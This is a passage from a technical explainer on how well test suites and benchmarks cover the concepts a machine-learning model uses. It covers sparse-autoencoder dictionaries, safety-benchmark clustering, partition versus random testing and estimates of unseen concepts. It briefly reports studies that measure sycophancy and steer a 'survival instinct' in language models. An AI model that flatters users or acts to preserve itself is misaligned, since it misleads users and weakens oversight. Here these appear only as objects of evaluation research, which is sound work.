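They conclude that 10 prompts are too few but that even 20 give reasonable results. With 20, however, replacing ordinary prompts with effective ones lowered the combined score by 1.47 percent, where the third principle requires a rise. Smaller sets also shorten the concept list, since after subtracting the average, n prompts can define at most n − 1 directions. Ten prompts therefore give no more than nine directions and twenty no more than nineteen. (The same limit applies to a test in which the researchers varied the number of directions from 16 to 128, because 100 prompts can't define more than 99.)

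This test varies the number of prompts in the set but not their topics. A team that uses RACC should therefore base its calibration prompts on its own written rules, with several prompts for each rule, and publish the list of topics with the score. Wei and colleagues intend experts to choose the prompts in practice, and acknowledge that any labeling errors or missing categories in the benchmarks carry over to the coverage scores.

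### Clusters with names

A tester can group the prompts by topic, without using the tested model, to find gaps in coverage that can be named. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used a small, separate language model to convert the prompts from five safety benchmarks into lists of numbers, which they divided into six clusters. GPT-4 named the clusters after reading four prompts from each. The names included self-harm, privacy, illegal weapons and criminal planning.

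In the comparison, the GretelAI benchmark concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. A tester who relies on only one of them can see which topics to add, even for a closed model. But the method can't detect when two similarly worded prompts have different effects inside a particular model, which is the main reason to look at hidden states.

The cluster names also need checking. Bennion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fixed list of harm categories and the option to answer "Other", which it never used. A cluster that fits none of the categories could therefore have a misleading name. The clusters overlap somewhat, with an average separation score of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompt length may also affect the grouping, since the typical prompt in GretelAI and WildGuardMix has more than 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three benchmarks.

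## Sparse-autoencoder features as a concept list

A tester who uses RACC may learn that a suite misses direction 37, but not what that direction represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract thousands of directions from a model's hidden states, and a language model then writes a short text label for each one. These labels form a concept list that nobody had to write by hand. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Maty Bohacek and colleagues, presents Competency Gaps, a method that uses such lists to find what benchmarks fail to test.

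### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a second network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each active feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

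In the basic version, training minimizes this total:

```
squared error of the rebuilt hidden state + λ × sum of the feature activations
```

The first term keeps the rebuilt hidden state accurate, the second keeps most features inactive, and λ sets the balance. Nobody specifies which concepts to find. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to specialize in a pattern that recurs in the data.

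The two-neuron network from the section on neuron coverage shows why this can help. Its hidden states might be (1, 0) for a car, (0, 1) for a fox and (1, 1) for a cat. Suppose an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the cat from the first two features, with a total activation of 2, or from the third alone, with an activation of 1.41. Using the third incurs a smaller penalty, so the cat gets its own feature. A suite with only a car and a fox covers two of the three features, or 67 percent, whereas its neuron coverage was 100 percent.

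Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps k per token on average, so a complicated token can have more than k active features. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild the hidden state from a small first group of features alone, which encourages those features to represent broad concepts.

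Li and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The autoencoder represents each hidden state of 4,096 numbers as 65,536 features, about 20 of which are active. Training took 4.4 hours on four high-end graphics processors, and anyone with the trained autoencoder can reuse it for other tasks.

### Automatic labels

Training gives each feature a number but no name. Li and colleagues obtained labels in four steps:

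1. Find the ten short passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o mini, to summarize what they have in common, and allow it to answer "Cannot Tell".
3. Ask it again, in a separate conversation, whether the summary fits the passages.
4. Ask it whether the feature is relevant to the task, with the options "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" and "No".

The passages for one feature were questions about which banks, houses or people would be easiest to rob, and those for another were questions about how to cheat on a test. A third feature activated on the word "According", and the language model labeled that feature irrelevant to detecting toxic requests.

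Two graduate-level annotators checked samples of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected as relevant. They agreed that 84 to 86 percent were relevant and that 4 to 6 percent were not, depending on the task. They did not check the features it had rejected. Any relevant feature among those would be missing from the concept list, and measuring coverage would not reveal the omission.

A common way to test a label is to have a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.71 and 0.73, out of a perfect 1, for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many labels are therefore only rough descriptions. Labels are also based on the strongest activations, while Competency Gaps counts weak ones too. A feature labeled "robbery" may be weakly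 active on text that has nothing to do with crime.

### Coverage and performance scores

Competency Gaps starts by running every item of a benchmark through the model and its SAE. It averages each feature's activation over the tokens in an item, so long questions don't count for more than short ones. If a feature has activations of 0, 0, 1.2 and 0.4 on a four-token question, its activation on that item is 0.4.

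Each concept c then gets two scores for each benchmark b:

```
                    total activation of c over the items in b
coverage(b, c)    = ---------------------------------------------------------
                    average of this total over all concepts in the dictionary

                    sum over items of (score on the item × activation of c)
performance(b, c) = ---------------------------------------------------------
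                    total activation of c over the items in b
```

The score on an item is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a dictionary has three concepts, and two benchmarks, A and B, have two items each:

| Item | Answer | Arithmetic | Dates | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A2 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
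| B2 | wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In A, the totals for the three concepts are 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so coverage is 2, 1 and 0. Performance on arithmetic in A is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, because the model got the item with most of the arithmetic right. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Arithmetic | Dates | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage in B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
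| Cross-benchmark coverage | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Performance in A | 0.75 | 0.17 | undefined |
| Performance in B | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cross-benchmark performance | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |

Cross-benchmark coverage is the average over all benchmarks, with 0 for any in which the concept never activates. Cross-benchmark performance leaves those benchmarks out.

Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if its cross-benchmark coverage is below a small threshold, printed as e⁻⁵ (about 0.007). Of the remaining concepts, the lowest tenth are "underrepresented" and the highest tenth are "overrepresented". Every suite therefore has underrepresented concepts, however thorough it is. With a dictionary of about 45,000 concepts, there will be some 4,500 of them unless most of those concepts are missing.

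Coverage in this sense is also relative. It averages 1 within each benchmark, so coverage of one concept can rise only if coverage of others falls. Suppose the developers of B add a third item that activates only arithmetic, at 1.2. Coverage of dates drops from 2 to 1 and coverage of refusals from 0.5 to 0.25, even though B still contains all the old items. The neuron metric NLC has the same problem. A team can use the relative score to rank concepts within a suite, but not to decide when the suite is thorough enough.

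### What ten benchmarks left out

The main demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE from Goodfire, and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few concepts had coverage far above the average, and most were well below it. The ten concepts with the highest coverage included discussions of English football, "especially about Manchester teams", and a marker for the start of a new conversation. That marker probably activates on almost every prompt because of how the prompts begin, so its high coverage is weak evidence of what the benchmarks test.

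Many of the concepts with the lowest coverage concern the assistant, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. The analysis found 314 concepts missing from the whole suite, or 0.7 percent of the 45,199 concepts with relevance labels (the paper rounds this to 1 percent). The missing concepts include the assistant explaining its limitations, the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory classification and compliance.

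These gaps are plausible but not surprising, because none of the ten benchmarks tests refusals or long conversations. The procedure may also explain part of the result. For these benchmarks, the formulas use activations on the input, so a feature that responds to the assistant's reply has little chance to activate. Bohacek and colleagues did include replies when they analyzed Chatbot Arena conversations, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among those with the lowest coverage, so the procedure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

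The most convincing examples are those people can check without the SAE. In an analysis using Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, had very low coverage of compilation and computer security. None of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

The researchers also looked at pairs of concepts in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. "Cuba" almost never appeared together with "invasions or military conflict", and historical events rarely appeared with the Middle East. The researchers took these gaps to suggest that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Arab Spring were missing, then searched the questions and found none about either. As with roadworks on a freeway, checking the two concepts in each pair separately might have missed the gap. But a dictionary of 45,000 concepts has about a billion pairs, and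 most are of no interest, so someone still has to pick out the few that matter.

### Which concepts are relevant?

Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30 percent of the dictionary. This is not necessarily a fault, since a mathematics benchmark has no need for football. To separate real gaps from harmless ones, Bohacek and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether activating each concept would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark. They did this for the Llama dictionary and for a smaller one from Gemma 2 2B:

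| Benchmark | Relevant, Llama dictionary | Relevant, Gemma dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara (factual accuracy of summaries) | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 33.0% | 48.0% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 4.9% | 8.2% |

The two dictionaries give broadly the same ranking, and the paper presents this as evidence that relevance depends on the benchmark and not on the SAE. But the same model made both sets of judgments, so any bias it has would affect both rankings.

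Small labeling errors matter most for narrow benchmarks. Gemini labeled 2,232 of the 45,199 Llama concepts as relevant to WinoGrande. If it wrongly accepted 2 percent of the irrelevant concepts, nearly 900 of those 2,232 would be errors. WinoGrande does not need to cover these concepts, so counting them would lower its coverage without revealing a real gap.

To measure how such errors spread in their pipeline, Li and colleagues randomly flipped 20 percent of the relevance labels and compared the lists of missing features before and after. Only 67 percent of the features that appeared on either list appeared on both. A team that uses automatic relevance labels could generate them again with a second model and report how much the list of missing features changes.

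Readers could also disagree about whether the paper's examples are relevant gaps. AGI Eval lacked a concept labeled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence", which seems important for an exam. LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, lacked "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages", which is a gap only if its developers meant to test several languages.

Bohacek and colleagues advise against using the filtered lists for summary statistics and report their main results for the full dictionary. Using the full dictionary avoids having to judge which features are relevant, but it includes near-duplicates and low-quality features in the denominator.

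### Known weaknesses and the performance scores

The performance scores are meant to show which concepts a model handles badly. The highest-scoring concepts for Llama 3.1 8B included loops in programming and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". The lowest-scoring included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, formatting dates, palindromes and the addition operator. Earlier research had documented several of these weaknesses. The researchers also interpret high scores for helpfulness and low scores for refusal as a sign of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user.

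The scores do not support that interpretation, because the ten benchmarks do not test whether the model turns down inappropriate requests. A low score for "politely reject" means that the model often gave wrong answers to questions that activated this feature. In the worked example, the concept of refusing a request scores 0 because of item B2, which is mostly about dates, and the model may well have failed because of the dates. The paper acknowledges that a concept can also score badly simply because it activates on the hardest questions.

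The threshold for a model gap is also odd. A concept counts as a gap if its cross-benchmark performance is below the same small threshold, so the model must fail on almost everything that activates it. The paper nevertheless reports more than 8,000 gaps for Llama. Rare concepts may account for many of them. If a model answers half of all questions correctly and a concept activates on only three questions, the model will fail all three by chance one time in eight.

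A direct experiment can check whether a low score reflects a real weakness. The concept "Foreign languages, names" had a low score for Qwen3-4B. Bohacek and colleagues wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Accuracy fell from 80 to 30 percent when the names were included.

The approach is sound, but this test is too small. With ten runs each, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the names had no effect. The comparison also lacks a version with English names, so the drop could come from adding any names. A stronger test would use many problems and several sets of names.

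### Agreement with other methods

The appendices compare Competency Gaps with two other ways of finding weaknesses. Garak probes models for security and safety problems, and AutoDetect has language models write and grade test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each category in those tools to SAE concepts:

| Tool and model | Categories | Weak according to the tool | Of these, also flagged by Competency Gaps | All categories flagged by Competency Gaps |
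|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

Competency Gaps flagged almost every category, so it could hardly miss any of the known gaps, and the paper presents the fourth column as 98 to 100 percent recovery of them. A random choice of 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories would include 42.6 of the 43 weak ones on average, slightly more than Competency Gaps did. For Gemma, Competency Gaps flagged every category in both tools. Even in the first row, a random choice of nine categories would include all three weak ones about half the time.

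The way categories are matched to concepts probably explains this. A category apparently counts as weak if any of its matching concepts is weak, and the paper's examples list five concepts per category. More than 10,000 of Gemma's roughly 16,000 concepts were gaps, so five concepts chosen at random would include at least one gap over 99 percent of the time.

A third comparison used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model judges whether each test prompt calls for qualities such as creativity or technical accuracy. Its judgments sometimes differed sharply from the feature coverage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the judge found no prompts that required creativity, but concepts related to creativity had the highest average coverage of the seven qualities. The same happened on three other benchmarks, where the judge found that at most 15 percent of prompts required creativity.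 One possible reason is that school problems are often written as little stories, which can activate features related to creative writing even when the model doesn't have to write creatively.

EvalTree and Competency Gaps also describe weaknesses in different terms. For a small DeepSeek model, EvalTree found a weakness in problems about the roots of polynomials, while Competency Gaps found weaknesses in "boxed numerical answers" and multi-digit numbers. A test developer can write more polynomial problems, but the weakness in boxed answers may only be a matter of format.

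### Would another dictionary have the same gaps?

If retraining an SAE produces different features, it also produces a different concept list. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired each feature with one feature in the reference, based once on the encoder and once on the decoder. A feature counted as recovered if both pairings chose the same partner and the directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

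| Training tokens | Recovered, SAE with a penalty | Recovered, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The smaller SAEs often reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as the reference did, so an SAE can reconstruct them well and still have a different list of features. In one moderately aligned pair of features, the label from one dictionary described cancer and other medical topics, while the label from the other described mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both labels described comparative adjectives.

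The experiment varied the amount of data, so it does not show how well two full-size SAEs would agree. The figures may overstate agreement, because two of the three example pairs have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing only the random seed produced substantially different features. In other work they cite, the unstable features carried little information and fell into groups that together spanned much the same directions each time.

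Broad themes may therefore survive retraining even if individual features don't. Bohacek and colleagues report a similar result after replacing Llama's dictionary with Gemma's. Llama's "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded to Gemma's broader "Dates and numeric sequences", and both were among the worst-performing concepts. They describe the agreement as thematic and do not match individual concepts between the two dictionaries.

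The scores barely changed across 100 repeats of the Llama analysis, each leaving out a random 20 percent of the benchmark items. The scores therefore don't depend on a few questions, but every repeat used the same SAE dictionary. A count such as 314 missing concepts is specific to one SAE. A team that tracks coverage over time should keep the dictionary fixed, or retrain it several times and report only the gaps that keep appearing.

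### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

A dictionary can also be incomplete. Bohacek and colleagues state that their method can't detect a gap for any concept that the SAE doesn't represent. A concept may be missing from the dictionary because the model never learned it, and testing it could then be especially valuable. It may also be present in the model but lost when the SAE rewrites the hidden states.

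Such losses are hard to measure in language models because nobody has a complete list of what the models represent. They are easier to check for with satellite images, since maps record what is on the ground. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied AlphaEarth, a data set in which a model summarizes a year of satellite observations of each 10-meter pixel as 64 numbers. The paper's SAEs rewrote these as 1,024 features, with about 16 active per pixel.

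They then counted how many of 159 map classes, such as cropland or water, at least one number or feature could recognize. To pass, it had to distinguish a random pixel of the class from a random other pixel at least 60 percent of the time:

| Representation | Classes recognized, out of 159 |
|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 |
| 64 principal components | 153 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 |
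| SAE with random directions and a trained encoder | 129 |
| SAE with a penalty | 111 |

All three SAEs covered fewer classes after training than at initialization, and one trained SAE covered fewer than an SAE with random directions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The count can understate what SAEs cover because it considers one feature at a time. Three features that respond to woody vegetation in different climates could together cover a class that none of them covers alone. But Competency Gaps also scores features one at a time, so if a benchmark covers only two of the three, the third appears as a gap even though the broad concept has plenty of tests.

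The SAE features were more specific than the original numbers. A typical number was related to 12 of 20 broad groups of classes, while 88 percent of the Matryoshka features were related to at most one. But 80 percent were related to none. Some of these may represent real things that the maps leave out, and others may not represent anything a person would name.

Random directions gave almost the same result, with 89 percent of those features related to at most one group. Benson and colleagues conclude that the specificity comes from having few active features, not from learning good ones. But the learned directions rebuilt the original numbers much more accurately, leaving 2.7 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 22 percent for the random ones.

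In research on language models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random directions nearly matched trained ones on common measures of interpretability. A study that uses SAE features as a concept list should include an SAE with random directions as a control. If the control gives similar gaps with equally plausible labels, the labels are poor evidence that the trained SAE's dictionary contains the right concepts.

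### Feature coverage and later performance

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that covering SAE features can matter, although they studied training data instead of tests. They compared Feature Activation Coverage, their ratio from the first section, with how well a model performed after training on the data. To change coverage directly, they also generated examples for 30, 60 or 100 percent of the features that their starting data lacked:

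| Task | Correlation of coverage with performance | Score at 30% | Score at 60% | Score at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 0.95 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 0.85 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| Steering sycophancy | 0.88 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 40.7 |
| Steering a "survival instinct" | 0.79 | 21.3 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions | 0.72 | 10.2 | 18.1 | 21.3 |

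(In the steering tasks, the score measures how far the researchers could push a behaviour up or down by adjusting the model's hidden states.)

The last three columns are better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed coverage themselves. Covering more features could also mean using more examples, which might explain part of the improvement. For toxic requests, they checked this by keeping the number of generated examples at 200, and performance still rose with coverage.

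The steering results are weaker than they look in the table. The starting data lacked only five relevant features for sycophancy and seven for the survival instinct, so each feature accounts for a large part of the coverage score. The sycophancy score at 30 percent also had a standard deviation of 28 points.

Li and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the data without using SAE features. They grouped the model's raw hidden states into clusters and generated examples for clusters with too little data. On toxic requests, this raised the score from 39.0 to 45.6, compared with 49.1 for full coverage of the missing SAE features. Much of the benefit may therefore come from filling gaps of any kind, with a further gain from using SAE features to find them.

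Counting how often or how strongly each feature appeared, instead of just whether it appeared, made little difference. In a version of the toxicity experiment with higher scores overall, the model scored 62.6 with the yes-or-no count, 61.7 when the count included frequency and 63.0 when it included strength. The yes-or-no count may therefore be enough for choosing training data.

Like neuron coverage, feature coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. For toxic requests, the generated data covered 82 percent of the missing features at a threshold of 0, 46 percent at 1, and 41 percent at 2.

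The approach may not suit every skill. After preliminary tests on mathematics and programming, Li and colleagues caution that features from a single layer may not capture complex reasoning, which can depend on many layers working together.

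## What a covered concept says about remaining failures

A concept counts as covered as soon as one test contains it. Even if that test passes, the system may fail on many other inputs with the same concept. Researchers studied this problem for ordinary programs in the 1980s by comparing tests spread across input groups with tests picked at random.

### Partition testing and random testing

Partition testing divides the possible inputs into groups that don't overlap and takes at least one test from each. Random testing ignores the groups and draws from all inputs, ideally in the proportions that occur in use. Single concepts such as fog and night overlap, but full combinations of attribute values, such as "night, fog, freeway", form a partition.

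Let θ be the share of inputs in use on which the system fails, and θ_i the share within group i. (θ_i plays the same role as the probabilistic coupling between a concept and a weakness.) With n tests in total and n_i from group i, the probability of seeing at least one failure is:

```
random testing:     1 − (1 − θ)^n
partition testing:  1 − (1 − θ_1)^n_1 × (1 − θ_2)^n_2 × ... × (1 − θ_k)^n_k
```

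Suppose engineers divide driving scenes into ten groups. Ordinary daytime driving makes up 91 percent of use, and nine rarer groups make up 1 percent each. The system fails on 1 percent of all scenes, and the engineers test one scene from each group:

| Where the failures are | One test per group | Ten random tests |
|---|---|---|
| They fill one small group | 100% | 9.6% |
| Every group has the same failure rate | 9.6% | 9.6% |
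| All are in the large group | 1.1% | 9.6% |

In the first case, the test from the bad group is certain to fail. In the last case, only the test from the large group can fail, and the failure rate there is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1 percent. The suite covers all ten groups in every case.

The small groups make up 9 percent of use. If they also account for 9 percent of the failures, both methods produce 0.1 failures on average in ten tests. One test per group does better on this measure only if the small groups account for more than 9 percent of the failures.

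Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated partition and random testing and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective, although many testers had expected partition testing to win easily. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulation with other settings. One run used 25 groups, each with a 2 percent chance of a failure rate above 98 percent and otherwise a rate below 4.9 percent. One test per group found a failure 75 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for 25 random tests. A run with almost the same settings gave 66 and 60 percent, so differences of a few points may be chance. In the original simulation, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing takes less effort if drawing up the groups is more work than running seven extra tests.

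The simulated programs failed on about 4 percent of inputs, which Hamlet and Taylor consider much too high for released software. So they tried a case that resembles rare driving conditions, with 24 "hidden" groups and one exposed group. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden group had at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing completely, but random testing was significantly better if the chance was 1 in 1,000.

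Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing gains its advantage only from extra tests where failures are likely. They propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on suspect code, such as code that has failed before or that the least experienced programmer wrote. For a concept list, this would mean giving most of the tests to conditions that the engineers have reason to worry about. They also defend partition testing for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that nobody sees one until the software is in use.

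One test per group would be enough if the system either succeeded on every input in the group or failed on every one. Hamlet and Taylor explain why testers can't count on this, using the example of a program that classifies triangles. The program may correctly print "equilateral" for an equilateral triangle but also print it wrongly for some isosceles ones. To make the groups uniform, the tester would have to divide the inputs by what the program prints as well as by what it should print. Showing that the two never differ would amount to proving the program correct.

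### Tests in proportion to use

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with a mathematical analysis. They proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all groups have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe a more general result, that the guarantee holds for groups of any size if each group's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs. Any other allocation does worse than random testing for some programs.

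In the driving example, the smallest proportional suite has 100 tests, of which 91 come from the large group. If the failures fill a small group, the suite is still certain to find one. If they are all in the large group, the probability of finding one is 63.4 percent, about the same as for 100 random tests.

When exact proportions are impossible, Chen, Tse and Yu suggest starting with one test per group and giving each further test to the group with the fewest tests for its size. Here the next 90 tests would all go to ordinary daytime driving. None of them would raise concept coverage, which reached 100 percent after the first ten.

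Proportional sampling is a cautious strategy for testers who don't know where the failures are. Its gains over random testing are modest. In an experiment with planted errors, a version with equal-sized groups and one test per group did about 7.5 percent better than random testing on average and 27 percent better at most. Engineers who have good reason to suspect that a rare condition causes failures should test it more often than proportional sampling would.

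### What passing tests rule out

A system with failure rate θ passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − θ)^n. If this probability is below 5 percent, the tester can exclude that failure rate with 95 percent confidence. After n passes and no failures, the highest rate that remains plausible is:

```
1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Passes without a failure | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
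| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above about 10% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

One passing test in fog therefore rules out only failure rates above 95 percent in fog. Thirty passes rule out failure rates above about 10 percent, but only if the 30 scenes are independent random examples of driving in fog, rather than edited copies of one photograph.

Passing one test in each group can show even less about overall use than passing the same number of tests drawn at random from use. Suppose a system fails on 95 percent of ordinary daytime scenes and on nothing else. It fails in 86 percent of use, but it has a 5 percent chance of passing one test from each of the ten groups. Passing ten random tests would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any overall failure rate above 26 percent.

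Hamlet and Taylor give similar figures for ordinary software. One passing test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. To be 99 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester must run about 4.6 million random tests without a failure.

Long concept lists make this harder. Suppose a list has 200 concepts and the system fails on 10 percent of the inputs containing each concept. With 30 tests per concept, about eight of the 200 concepts would show no failures, because 0.9^30 is 4.2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that every concept's failure rate is below 10 percent, the team would need about 79 passing tests per concept, or nearly 16,000 tests if each contains one concept. Hamlet and Taylor call partition testing a "divide and founder" strategy for a similar reason, which is that confidence in the whole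 requires higher confidence in each part.

### When the detector is wrong

These calculations assume that the tests really contain the concept, but a single false alarm can mark an absent concept as covered, as in the earlier fog example. With 1,000 tests, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent and independent errors, the probability of this for one absent concept is:

```
1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3 percent
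```

A detector's false positives can greatly inflate a coverage score. If 150 of 200 listed concepts are present, true coverage is 75 percent, but measured coverage would be almost 100 percent, even with a detector that is right 99.5 percent of the time on inputs without the concept.

Requiring more detections per concept makes absent concepts less likely to count as covered, but it does the same to rare ones. An absent concept produces five false alarms on average, so with a minimum of 12 detections it would count as covered about 0.5 percent of the time. But a concept with five real examples would count as covered only about a quarter of the time, even if the detector found all five. The team could instead check the flagged inputs by hand, which would mean looking at about 250 cases for the 50 absent concepts.

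### Estimating how many concepts are still unseen

A tester can't list the concepts that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour the way ecologists treat species. The Good-Turing estimate is:

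```
                                     species seen exactly once
chance that the next input is new =  -------------------------
                                     inputs examined
```

Suppose engineers examine 1,000 random scenes from real driving, and 12 concepts appear exactly once. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. To see why, remove each scene in turn and check whether it contains a concept that the other 999 lack. If the 12 concepts are in 12 different scenes, this is true of 12 scenes out of 1,000, and the next scene from the road is in nearly the same position as a removed one. (Because one scene can bring several new concepts, the formula strictly estimates the average number of new concepts per scene. The chance of at least one cannot be higher than that average.)

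A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, uses the concepts seen twice to estimate the total number:

```
estimated total = number seen + (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)
```

If the engineers have seen 180 concepts, 12 of them once and 8 twice, the estimated total is 180 + 144/16 = 189. About nine concepts are unseen, so the scenes contain about 95 percent of the total.

Böhme demonstrated both estimates with AFL, a fuzzer, which is a tool that generates test inputs by making random changes to existing ones. It ran for a week on a widely used program for reading JPEG images. The species were paths through the program's code:

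| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The early estimate of the total number of paths was too high. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gives a total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408. Based on that later estimate, the fuzzer had found 91 percent of the paths in the first 12 hours.

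Böhme also uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. The bound holds because each species is defined by both the path and whether the program crashed, so the first crash always counts as a new species. A plain concept list leaves out whether the system passed, so if a car drives into a barrier in fog after a hundred good runs in fog, the list gains no new concept. To get the same kind of bound, the team would have to record each concept together with whether the system passed.

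If the team can check the system's outputs and all 1,000 random scenes pass, the team can use the formula from the previous part to exclude failure rates above 0.3 percent, a tighter limit than 1.2 percent. The Good-Turing estimate is most useful when software can easily detect concepts but people have to judge the outputs.

The scenes must also be a random sample of real use. Suppose a team chooses 100 test images so that each shows a different concept. Every concept appears once, so the formula gives a 100 percent chance that the next image will show a new concept, which reflects only how the team chose the images. Use can also change, so a sample from the summer may be a poor guide to new concepts in the winter.

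Even with a proper sample, the estimate can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n. For 1,000 inputs, that is an error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate of 1.2 percent. The error is usually smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

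False alarms can distort the estimate too. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and 50 concepts are absent from 1,000 scenes, it will report about 18 of the 50 exactly once. These would add 1.8 percentage points to the estimate.

The most serious limit is that the estimate cannot account for distinctions the detector never makes. If the detector labels everyone on foot as "pedestrian", then people crossing outside a crosswalk, as in the Uber crash, will never appear as a new concept. The estimate could fall close to zero while the list still lacked that concept. Gaps in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have the same effect.

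### Experiments with planted blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of input on which the system often fails but which its tests have not revealed. Several research groups have built methods that look for blind spots without a concept list, by searching for groups of similar images on which a classifier makes many errors. Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's blind spots, so it is hard to tell how many these methods miss. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by planting the blind spots themselves, so that they had a full list.

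Researchers trained 100 networks to decide whether a simple drawing contains a square. The drawings varied in six to eight features, such as the color of an object or whether it had stripes. The researchers planted one to three blind spots in each network. For each blind spot, they chose a combination of five to seven features and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. The trained networks were almost always wrong on images with those combinations and about 99 percent accurate on other images.

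Each of the four discovery methods then received correctly labeled test images and returned up to ten groups of images as suspected blind spots. The researchers developed one of these methods, PlaneSpot. It compresses the activations from the network's second-to-last layer to two numbers per image, clusters the images by these numbers and the network's confidence, and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

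A suspected group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80 percent of its images lie inside it. The method has discovered the blind spot if the groups that belong to it contain at least 80 percent of the blind spot's images between them. Suppose a blind spot consists of 50 images of zebras, and a method returns three groups:

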